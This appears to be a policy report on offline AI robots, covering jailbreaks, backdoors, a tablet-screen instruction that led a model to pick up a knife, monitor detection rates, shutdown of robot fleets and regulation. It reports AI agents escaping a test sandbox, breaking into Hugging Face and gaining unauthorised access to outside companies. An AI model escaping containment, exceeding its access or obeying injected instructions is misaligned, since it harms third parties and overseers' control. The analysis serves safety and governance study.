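If each jailbreak attempt has a 2% chance of success, someone whom the provider bans after three attempts has a 6% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who can make 200 attempts in private has a 98% chance. A robot could lock itself after repeated harmful requests, but an owner with full control of the machine could remove the lock or the screening model. A jailbreak that works on one robot will probably also work on others with the same weights.

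The mechanical safeguards that remain are valuable because they work whatever the AI model decides. A moving part of mass $m$ and speed $v$ has kinetic energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

so halving the speed limit cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. But a slow arm can still cut someone with a knife or put a phone in water. Zhu and colleagues point out that a path can be free of collisions and still end with an electronic device in a bowl of water. Only a model that understands what the objects are can prevent that.

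Some attacks also work on a disconnected robot. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and altered objects that mislead a robot's cameras. A backdoor is part of the model's weights, so an offline robot keeps it until someone replaces the weights file. Malicious written instructions also work offline, because the robot reads them through its own camera. In RoboRisk, GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction on a tablet screen and picked up a knife instead of the ketchup.

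### What Google tells developers to add

Google treats its on-device robot models as needing additional safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach, from reasoning about safety before acting to avoiding collisions. For On-Device 2, Google DeepMind recommends an embodied reasoning model to check whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers to manage collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware.

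The controllers and the hardware mechanisms can work offline, but Google's own reasoning model, ER 2, is available only online. A developer who wants to follow the advice without a network connection has to find another reasoning model that runs onboard. The first on-device model also relied on an online service, since Parada wrote in 2025 that Google handled the meaning and content of requests through its Live API.

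ER 2 is useful for safety when it is available. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. A simple proximity sensor could do this offline, though it couldn't tell whether a child was about to pull a pan off the stove. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) rules out uses where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the advice to use such a model as a safety layer, since a household robot that handles knives could injure someone if the layer failed.

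Google's safety measures for On-Device 2 include collision rates, movement quality and performance in unfamiliar conditions. None of these shows whether the model refuses harmful instructions. Google argues that the model avoids the usual risks of generated content because it outputs only movements. This prevents it from writing something abusive, but also from explaining a refusal. Google DeepMind had listed jailbreaking among the risks of the first on-device model.

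Parada advised developers to test the complete system on ASIMOV and have people try to break every layer of it. For a robot that may lose its connection, developers should repeat those tests with the connection switched off, because disconnection removes one of the layers.

### Whether compression weakens refusals

None of these experiments isolates the effect of quantisation or distillation on refusals. Cui et al. and Jindal et al. compare different models, with different training data, ages and purposes. RoboBrain2.0-7B accepted many more harmful requests than InternVL3.5-8B, although the two are nearly the same size, so a small model's poor score is not evidence that shrinking caused it.

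A test of quantisation's effect on safety would have to give the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of one model the same harmful and safe requests and, for a robot, also observe what it does. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA's success rate fell at 4 bits, which suggests that a compressed model may drop more objects but doesn't show whether it would obey harmful instructions more often.

Distillation could also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If the student model's training data include few such requests, it has few refusals to imitate. Developers can add examples of refusals, and the retrained Qwen3.5-2B suggests that even a very small model can learn from them. Builders should test refusals after compressing a model and, if necessary, retrain it before deployment.

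### What a connection exposes

The case for disconnecting a robot is strongest where the connection itself causes harm. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, sent sensor and status data to two outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, lists joint positions, battery status, motion readings and recurring sound recordings among the data. It does not list video, but the same kind of connection could carry images from the cameras of a robot in a home.

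The robot could also help someone attack other computers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI hacking program on the G1, and the program prepared an attack on the manufacturer's cloud servers but did not carry it out. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, and the paper recommends defences based on the same kind of program, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The data transfers are a more concrete finding, and other researchers with a G1 can check them.

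*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes both sophisticated protections and critical flaws in the G1. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues took the robot apart, inspected its files and observed its network traffic. They partly decoded its encryption, yet they call its security design the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that other robots on the market are less secure.

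A robot with no network connection can't send out sound or video, and nobody can take it over from another country. Safety checks that run onboard also keep working when a network fails, while a robot that relies on a remote check has to stop or carry on without it.

A passer-by might be able to reach a robot through Bluetooth even when its internet connection is off, so a robot with Bluetooth on is not fully offline. In 2025 researchers disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of Unitree robots. The set-up relied on an encryption key built into the software. Anyone who extracts such a key from one robot can use it against others that share it, from within Bluetooth range.

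A disconnected robot also won't receive a security fix until someone installs it by hand. The fix matters less if the builder has removed every radio, because an attacker then needs physical access to the machine. But the memory stick used for the update can also carry malicious software, so the robot should check the manufacturer's digital signature before it installs anything.

Better engineering can reduce these risks without disconnecting the robot. The survey of four-legged robots finds large differences in security between manufacturers and describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a widely accepted benchmark. Price and intended customers explain part of these differences, so a household may not be able to afford the more secure robot.

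An owner could also block the robot's internet access except for a short update each month. This keeps intruders out most of the time and still lets the robot receive security fixes. But it doesn't protect the owner from a manufacturer that collects data, because the robot can store its recordings and send them during the update.

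## Whether an AI running in robots could still be switched off

Someone standing next to an offline robot can usually stop it, but stopping an AI system that runs in a very large number of robots could be much harder. The argument for this worry has four steps:

1. Today's most capable AI systems need data centres.
2. Data centres are few and easy to find, so people could power them down in an emergency.
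3. A system that could run inside many robots would have no such common point of control.
4. Putting such systems into robots would therefore weaken shutdown as a last resort.

Different authors defend or reject the separate steps, and most of them write about AI in general and mention robots only in passing.

### What ties a model to a data centre

The newest AI models run in companies' data centres rather than on users' devices. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, points out that turning off a phone therefore does not affect the AI its owner is talking to.

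Only a model's size and the speed people want from it keep it in a data center. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained that digital computers can run the same model on physically different hardware. He calls such a model "immortal" because destroying one machine leaves every other copy intact. If benchmark scores are a fair guide, a given level of ability reaches small hardware within about a year, so the latest model still needs a data center but older ones stop needing one over time.

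Hinton contrasts this with analogue hardware, which would use very little power by exploiting the quirks of each individual chip. A model trained on such a chip would work only on that chip. When the chip broke, the model's knowledge would be lost unless a newer machine had learned to imitate it, a process Hinton calls slow and painful. Jetson Thor and its rivals are digital. If robot makers ever switched to analogue chips to save battery power, their robots' models would be harder to copy and easier to get rid of permanently.

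### Whether powering down data centres would be enough

*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the second premise but argues that control over energy matters most where dangerous AI activity depends on large, concentrated and visible infrastructure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, relies on the same concentration. It proposes that governments halt dangerous advances in AI and track AI chips to check compliance. Tracking is much easier when most of the chips that matter are in a few buildings.

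Others doubt that shutdown would work even now. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that a company can switch off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many, so no single switch would stop them. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that companies dislike switching off products that earn money, and that a sufficiently capable AI might have copies running elsewhere before its developer noticed a problem. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at the separate steps of copying themselves, but it tests them in simplified settings and cautions that success there may not carry over to real conditions.

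Vermeer (2025), in the RAND research paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines what the United States could do once a dangerous system had spread around the world. He sets aside local measures such as cutting power to data centres, though he considers them likely to be critical to any overall strategy. The global measures look poor. One is exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that strong pulses over the whole contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and ordinary buildings would still shield many computers. Shutting down the internet would hinder the AI's spread but also cripple essential services, and might not fully succeed. He concludes that people should focus on preventing such a situation.

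These objections weaken the argument about robots because they apply to any system that can run outside data centres. A laptop with 128 GB of memory can hold the same models as Thor, and people own far more laptops than robots. Small, capable models would remove the common point of control even if nobody put them in robots. A robot adds a body that could do some of the physical work of keeping computers running, which people do now.

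### What an offline robot still needs

A robot with no data link still depends on other people and machines, and losing their help would stop it at very different speeds.

| What it needs | Main source today | How long it could work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Charging | The electricity grid | About 5 hours for a humanoid with Thor and a 2 kWh battery |
| Spare parts | Factories and repair technicians | Until an essential part wears out |
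| Replacement chips | A few chip factories | Until its computer fails, probably years |
| New training | A developer's data centre | Indefinitely, with ageing abilities |
| Contact with other robots | A radio or cable link | Indefinitely, but alone |

Refusing to recharge a robot is the quickest way to control it, but this gives people little control over a fleet. A million humanoids working around the clock at 430 watts each would use 430 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. A grid operator can disconnect a data centre, but to cut power to the robots it would have to cut off the homes, shops and hospitals where they charge.

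Spare parts work more slowly. If robots fail at random, on average after a time $\tau$, and nobody repairs them, the share of the fleet still working after time $t$ is

$$e^{-t/\tau}$$

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how much robots' need for repairs matters. Cotra works at METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Lee writes about AI and robotics. Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow grinds down. Without repairs, a fleet of such robots would shrink to 2% of its size in four weeks. If the average robot lasted a year, 37% would still be working after a year and 10% after 2.3 years, and more would survive if someone used broken robots for parts. Withholding parts could wear down a fleet over years, but it would not help in an emergency that lasts an afternoon.

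Chip factories are a better point of control for new robots than for existing ones, though a builder who can't get chips also can't replace a broken computer in an existing robot. Cotra describes the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the bottleneck in making AI chips. Axios describes a related 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid operating licence. A licence that expires would suit an offline robot, because the robot would stop when the licence ran out, without needing to receive a message. Unless someone renewed the licence in time, this would also stop a rescue robot working in a collapsed mine. The think tank says existing versions of the technology need better protection against tampering.

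Offline robots lose one of the main advantages that Hinton sees in digital models. Thousands of connected copies can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights.

### One robot and a million

Axios quotes President Trump as saying that people will always have something to stop AI systems, and he imagined using "a little gear" on a robot he didn't like. This is roughly right for a single robot. People can press its stop button, keep away from it, or lock a door and wait for its battery to run down, though it could hurt someone first.

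Switching off a large fleet requires everyone to act at about the same time. *Can't we just unplug it?*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, raises the question of who "we" are and how we would agree to unplug something, and notes that people can't react in time if a system becomes powerful quickly enough. Suppose the maker of a million offline household robots discovers a serious fault and asks every owner to switch theirs off. If 95% of owners hear the warning and act on it, 50,000 robots keep running. The owners who ignore it may be the ones who depend on their robots most, such as people who need help getting out of bed.

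On the other hand, a million robots in private homes would have roughly a million people near them, each able to stop one without asking permission or waiting for a company to give up revenue. This protection is weakest where robots work without people around, such as in mines, at sea or in automated warehouses.

Also, a fleet loses its common point of control only if each robot carries its own planner. Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a robot economy in which superintelligent systems in a data centre direct the robots as they weld, screw and build. Cutting that link would leave the robots without direction, so the third premise doesn't apply to them. Kokotajlo still expects such an economy to lead to an AI takeover by default. He worries that the AI could pursue its goals better without people, and by then nobody may be able to switch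 off the data centre.

### Robots that build robots

In an essay from January 2026, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they rely on, could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. Such a population would have to repair its power supply, mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch them into chips. It would then be supplying every item in the table above itself.

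Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast an economy like this could grow. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. In simplified form, with nothing set aside for consumption, such an economy satisfies

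$$x = Ax + gBx$$

where $x$ lists the output of each industry, $A$ gives the inputs that each unit of output uses up (including replacements for worn-out equipment), $B$ gives the equipment and buildings needed to produce it, and $g$ is the growth rate. All output is either used up or turned into new capacity. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / g$, so an economy that doubles every year has a $g$ of about 0.69. Real economies grow far more slowly because, among other reasons, new factories are useless without workers. If robots can do all the work and industry can build robots, that limit disappears.

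Binder finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with realistic construction times. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. The first doubling would take several years for overall production and about four years for electricity generation.

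In *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview published by the research group Forethought, Binder estimates roughly annual doubling, even under heavy regulation. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?* They divide the process into three phases: AI directing human labour, machines that reproduce themselves, and manufacturing with atomic precision. Weekly doubling is much more speculative than Binder's estimate, which assumes no new technology beyond an AI able to do human cognitive work.

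Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10. To support his slower timeline, Lee cites Starship, whose simple delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't, and Waymo, which has working driverless cars but needs years to build up its fleet.

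Cotra and Lee are closer on growth than these numbers suggest. Cotra mentions production of around 10,000 humanoids a year. If that doubled every year, it would reach 100 million after about 13 years, and Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. They disagree mainly about when this growth can start. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are held back mostly by their AI, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their hands, batteries and durability are also far from good enough. He adds that the semiconductor industry depends on knowledge nobody has written down, so if all its workers vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those jobs because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

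Binder argues that if one task in 20 resisted automation, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is a good argument about growth, and it is also reassuring about shutdown, because an economy that needs people for one task in 20 stops if they refuse to do it. Lee expects robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs for a long time, with a person on hand to do the rest, for example in a Chilean mine or up a telephone pole.

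The number of people the AI would need may therefore matter more than the number of robots it has. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She worries about that number falling to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of coerced or willing helpers could then be enough.

A robot economy couldn't consist of offline robots. Running a smelter requires knowing how much ore is coming, and running a robot factory requires knowing which parts are failing. Machines that did without people would need to communicate a lot with one another. People could try to cut that communication, but this might be difficult. Vermeer considers the possibility that an AI could use shielded robots to survive an electromagnetic attack, in which case people would have crippled their own power and communications for little gain.

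### How disconnection contains a failure

The opposing case starts with what AI agents did in 2026. OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment with internet access only for downloading software tools. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the wider internet, where they were active for four days and broke into Hugging Face. They also used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies.

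All of these intrusions went through a network. A robot with no data link could not have carried them out, however capable its model, and could not have sent a copy of its model elsewhere. It also could not have worked with other agents at a distance, as the OpenAI agents did. If its model misbehaves, the robot can damage only what it can physically reach.

The robot must actually be isolated, though. OpenAI's sandbox had a narrow opening that the models widened, and Anthropic's models had internet access because an outside contractor had wrongly provided it. A robot with its Wi-Fi switched off in a settings menu still has a radio, so it is more like those test systems than like a robot built without one.

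Without a network connection, developers also lose their means of noticing trouble. Axios reports that OpenAI now uses an AI monitor to read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff, who must pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, though the company made that assessment after the event. A comparable system could not alert anyone to trouble with an offline robot.

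Such monitoring is far from complete. Anthropic tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only 8 every time. If they caught the other 12 between one and nine times out of ten, the average chance of detecting an attack on a single attempt was between 23% and 47%. Axios reports an overall detection rate of 50%, but that is the share of attacks caught at least once in ten tries. The attacks were specially designed, so everyday misbehaviour may be easier to spot, but the safeguard lost by disconnecting still misses a lot.

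A rough calculation shows how delay adds to the harm from an ordinary fault. Suppose 10,000 robots share a defect that causes ten accidents a day in total, and their maker needs ten reports to recognise the pattern. If the robots are connected, the maker receives those reports on the first day. If technicians instead collect each robot's logs once a month, with visits spread evenly over the month, the tenth report arrives after almost eight days, when about 77 accidents have happened. Witnesses may phone the company sooner, but the repair also takes longer to reach offline robots.

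Whether robots are safer connected or offline depends on how a failure would spread. An AI that tries to break into other computers does less harm offline. Isolation can't contain a defect in the weights, because every robot leaves the factory with it, and robots that never communicate may still make the same mistake at the same time. For household robots with today's abilities, shared defects seem the more likely problem, which favours some kind of connection. Containment would matter much more for a model capable of what OpenAI's agents did.

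Robots could also carry a radio receiver, but no transmitter, and accept only a digitally signed command to stop. Their maker could then halt the whole fleet at once, and the robots still could not contact other computers by radio. Robots in mines or under the sea would miss the signal, and the maker would learn of a fault only when somebody reported it.

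## Laws and oversight that depend on a connection

Governments usually have to go through the company that runs a powerful AI model to find out how people use it or to stop a particular use. They can't do that when the model runs offline inside a robot.

### What a provider can see and stop

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered in May 2026 and found that all four could trace requests to an identified account. OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google kept its logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. Some researchers want cloud companies to check customers' identities as thoroughly as banks do. The seller of an offline robot could check the buyer's identity once, but would not learn who later used the robot or bought it second-hand.

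Cloud companies could also monitor use. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues describe software that scans for dangerous requests and unusual bursts of computing, and opens a customer's logs only when the signals together suggest misuse. They doubt that this would be legal and affordable on the scale required. In an offline robot, a warning sign would stay in the log until someone collected it.

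Anthropic can slow, suspend or end a customer's access, and OpenAI retires old models after giving notice. Neither measure affects a copy of a model running in a disconnected robot, though authorities can still seize the robot if they know where it is.

Without a connection, incidents are still reported when injured people go to hospital or owners complain, but more slowly. Near misses are more likely to go unreported, because the robot's own log is often the only record of them.

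Controls on large computing clusters still apply while a developer trains the model, before anyone installs it in a robot. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A common estimate is

$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

A dense model with 27 billion parameters, trained on the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 family, would take about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, below the threshold. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold only after training on 128 trillion tokens. The presumption may therefore not apply to many of the best models for Jetson Thor, although the European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Over time, models of a given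 ability will also become less likely to reach the threshold, since Ansari estimates that the training computation they need falls by about a factor of three each year.

### Ratings that assume a cooperative company

Ansari's main contribution is a list of 20 ways to govern AI models while people are using them, such as logging requests, filtering outputs and limiting how many requests a customer can make. Commercial products already exist for 15 of them. Ansari also rates each method against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of resources with four roles: the model's developer, a company that deploys it, a user, and someone who retrains it.

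The methods work best against a user with few resources, with 13 of the 20 rated adequate. None is rated adequate against a state that deploys a model, and only three offer partial protection, mainly because a state can run the model on its own machines. The owner of an offline robot also runs the model on their own machine, and needs only an open-weight model and a computer that costs about $3,500. The ratings are much better for deployers with few resources, but they assume that these deployers still buy their AI from a commercial platform.

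Ansari acknowledges this by treating local use as a limit on the ratings, and notes that a model on an unsupervised consumer machine has no shared monitoring. Ansari suggests control through the chips as a fallback. The ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven of the 20 methods and agreed exactly on five.

Retraining can remove a model's learned refusals, as Ansari stresses, but it leaves a provider's separate filters and account limits in place. In an offline robot, the owner may control those filters too.

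Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that pre-release tests reveal less and less about what a model will be able to do, because other people keep adding tools, data and computing power to it. They count a body among these additions and call the result "embodiment gain". The model's weights stay the same, but errors that would only have affected its text can now cause physical injuries, such as burns. The argument is reasonable, but they list embodiment as a future concern and don't measure how much ability a body adds.

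One proposal would have model developers work with hardware makers on testing, and companies further down the supply chain take on part of the responsibility. Both measures work for offline robots because they apply before sale. The proposal also calls for continued monitoring after release, which mostly does not work without a connection. Monitoring would matter most for a robot that learned by changing its own weights, since the model might drift from the version that passed the tests without anyone outside noticing.

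### Gaps in policy on robots

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) compared US, EU and UK policies on robots, driverless vehicles and AI software. They found no adequate way to certify robots that move freely between homes, shops and schools. They also found few reliable tests of such robots' abilities and vague rules on monitoring them after sale. They think it is unrealistic to expect laboratories that now test locks and materials to evaluate a robot's AI.

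The vagueness about monitoring directly affects offline robots. The EU Machinery Regulation requires that "it shall be possible at all times to correct the machinery". Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means adjusting a robot's actions as it works, sending it a new model over the air, or something else. An offline robot can comply if a technician is allowed to make the correction with a memory stick, but not if correction has to be immediate and remote.

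The Machinery Regulation requires one year of data on safety decisions, while the AI Act requires at least six months of logs. A manufacturer that keeps everything for a year satisfies both.

The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a machine alone makes a decision with serious consequences for them. Perlo and colleagues suggest that governments could ban robots from situations where nobody could intervene. Such a ban would rule out an offline security robot that decides by itself whom to admit to a shelter, but not an offline robot that only cleans floors.

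Drone law shows that regulators can write rules for a lost connection. The UK requires drones to be able to land safely if communication fails. No comparable rule specifies what a humanoid robot must do when it loses its connection to its planner.

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), Liu argues that governments will notice the effects of robots too late, respond too slowly, and help affected workers even later. Liu is mainly concerned with jobs, and wants large employers to report which robots and model versions they use, where, for how many hours and on what tasks. A review might begin if the robots' hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu offers these thresholds as illustrations and has not tested them.

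This kind of reporting doesn't need connected robots, because a warehouse company can read an hour meter and file a form. Households are unlikely to do the same, so offline home robots would be much harder to count. Liu concedes that there is little data on the use of general-purpose robots, and the paper doesn't measure how long any of the three delays lasts. The paper gives a good reason to collect data but doesn't show that governance lag is the biggest risk.

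### The law in December 2026

The table lists the current status of the main rules and whether each requires a data link to the robot. Liu gives the dates for the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Need for a link |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Mostly none, except for remote supervision of some mobile machines |
| EU AI Act | Applies in part; duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | None for duties before sale; monitoring after sale is easier with one |
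| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | None for updates by hand; automatic updates need one |
| US listing of foreign-made robots | In effect since 28 July 2026 | None for enforcement, but connections are a main reason for it |
| China's standard system for humanoids | Published in February 2026 | None |
| ISO robot safety standards | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | None for basic physical safety |
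| US directive on autonomous weapons | Department policy, not a statute | No general requirement |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty in force | Depends on what states agree |

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and treats a robot as a product that must be safe when sold. Machines generally need an emergency stop, and an autonomous machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. If a machine uses wireless control, losing the signal must not create a hazard. The exception in the table concerns autonomous mobile machines, which must, where relevant, let a supervisor remotely receive information from them and stop them. A fully offline robot cannot do this, so its manufacturer would have to show that the requirement is not relevant.

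The AI Act now affects robots less directly than it did when Perlo and colleagues complained that it overlapped with the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both laws in July. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act to avoid such overlaps. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will go into the Machinery Regulation instead.

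The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component, which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. According to its introductory text, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for automation or convenience don't qualify. On that reading, a model that screens a household robot's actions for danger would be a safety component, while the planner that decides to carry boiling water might not be. The introductory text only guides interpretation, so courts may still treat a planner as a safety component if its mistakes can injure people.

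Other parts of the AI Act apply whether or not a robot has a connection. The law firm Steptoe notes that the July amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the bans on certain uses. One of these bans covers most systems that infer workers' emotions. An inspector would probably have to examine an offline robot to find out whether it was breaking this ban.

EU lawmakers have already made some of a provider's duties depend on how much control it keeps. Under its new ban on AI-generated intimate images, the EU expects providers that keep control through a platform to follow up cases of misuse, and it considers open-source release when judging which corrections are reasonable. If lawmakers took the same approach to robots, a manufacturer could reduce its duties after sale by giving up its connection to the robots.

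The Cyber Resilience Act covers products whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. This includes physical connections, so a robot that receives updates through a USB port is probably covered even if it has no radio. Manufacturers have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. They also have to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw, so a manufacturer that hears about an attack on an offline robot three weeks late can still report it on time.

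### Foreign robots and national standards

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission, which must authorise most electronic devices before they are sold, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to a list of equipment it considers a security risk. The category covers mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged robots. New foreign models cannot get the authorisation they need for import or sale, according to the law firm Fenwick. Another firm, Pillsbury, says models authorised before that date may be exempt. The rule applies to every foreign country, though Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that many people understand it to be aimed at China.

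Government security officials quoted in the FCC's notice (2026) warn that attackers could use robots' network connections to spy on Americans or take control of the machines. Unitree's G1 sent data to outside servers, which shows that the concern about spying is realistic. A robot without a radio would avoid most of this danger, but it wouldn't address the officials' other objection, which is to depending on foreign suppliers. A manufacturer can ask the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) for an exemption, and the lack of a radio would be a good argument for one if the department could verify it.

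China's 2026 standard system sets priorities for technical standards in six areas of humanoid robotics, but Liu points out that it doesn't require companies to report where they use robots. China's 2023 rules on generative AI depend much more on a connection. They require companies that offer AI services to the public to act when they find a user breaking the law, for example by restricting or suspending the service. A company cannot do this to a model in an offline robot. Remote updates also worry Chinese officials, who introduced new rules on updates for driverless cars partly because a manufacturer could use an update to conceal a defect, according to Perlo and colleagues.

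International safety standards mostly concern the robot itself. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, and ISO 13482, for service robots, deal with matters such as assessing risks and stopping safely. Perlo and colleagues note that even recent revisions don't address highly autonomous robots capable of advanced reasoning. ISO announced in May 2025 that it would write a standard for humanoid robots.

### Weapons that lose contact

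The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so a weapon without a data link can comply. The original 2012 version prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting targets that a person had not already chosen if they lost communication. The drones that follow a marked vehicle after jamming cuts the pilot's link would comply with that rule.

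The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons, and a separate group of government experts in Geneva had until the end of 2026 to propose elements of an agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict others by type of target, place, duration and scale. A weapon can follow such restrictions offline if someone programs them in before launch. The Committee also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons and deactivate them in time, which generally requires a link. States that adopted both proposals would have to decide whether a weapon may continue an attack after it loses contact.

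### Recorders, stops and registration

Perlo and colleagues propose that robots carry an event recorder, like the black box in an aircraft, that preserves what the sensors detected and, if possible, the robot's reasoning in the minutes before an accident. To make tampering visible, the recorder can give each entry a digital fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

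Here $r_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, and $H$ is a function whose output changes unpredictably if any part of its input changes. A protected chip signs each fingerprint. If the owner later edits an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Deleting the latest entries is harder to detect because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. To reveal such a deletion, a connected recorder could send its newest fingerprint elsewhere, while an offline one needs a counter in the protected chip that nobody can turn back.

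Storage limits how much the robot can record. At 12 megabits per second, one of the compressed video settings in Microsoft's handover test, ten minutes of video takes up 0.9 GB and a year of eight-hour days almost 16,000 GB. The robot could therefore keep a few minutes of video around each incident and a much smaller log of its decisions for the full year. The recorder would hold scenes from people's homes, and Perlo and colleagues warn that it would give thieves another way to steal private data. The recordings help investigators find the cause of an accident but do not prevent it.

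A physical stop works immediately and without a network, so it is the easiest of these proposals to support. Under existing machine standards, an emergency stop may cut power at once or halt the machine in a controlled way and then cut power. Humanoids need the second kind so they can kneel or sit before losing power. Legislators could also require a stop that people can reach from behind the robot or from a wheelchair.

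Registration links a robot to someone responsible for it. US drones broadcast their identity and location by radio, and Perlo and colleagues suggest something similar for robots. A robot that broadcasts is not fully offline, but if it has no receiver, attackers cannot send it commands by radio. A visible number plate can identify a robot without any radio, though it doesn't broadcast the robot's location. Registration doesn't reveal what a robot is doing, but it helps a manufacturer reach owners during a recall, as long as owners update the register when they sell.

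### Signed updates and licences that lapse

The manufacturer can sign each model update with a secret key, and the robot can check the signature with the matching public key. The check needs no connection, so the update can arrive on a memory stick. The robot should also refuse older versions, or someone could reinstall a model with a known fault. If the robot runs only signed files, its owner can't easily replace the model with a version retrained to accept harmful requests.

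This protection also stops honest owners from installing a better open-weight model or fixing a fault themselves, and if the manufacturer goes out of business, nobody can sign a repair. A regulator could require manufacturers to deposit a spare key with a trusted organisation. Signatures also don't make anyone install an update, so a robot can run a faulty but properly signed model for years.

Licences that lapse unless renewed, like those proposed for AI chips, address that weakness. The robot accepts only signed renewals, and it needs a protected clock or a counter of operating hours so its owner can't set the date back. If the manufacturer discovers a dangerous fault, it stops issuing renewals until the owner installs the repair.

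The length of the licence determines how quickly this works. Suppose a faulty fleet causes $a$ accidents a day, each licence lasts $D$ days, and the expiry dates are spread evenly. If nobody installs the repair, the number of further accidents is

$$a \times \frac{D}{2}$$

In the fleet of 10,000 robots with ten accidents a day, monthly licences would allow about 150 more accidents, weekly licences about 35 and daily licences about 5.

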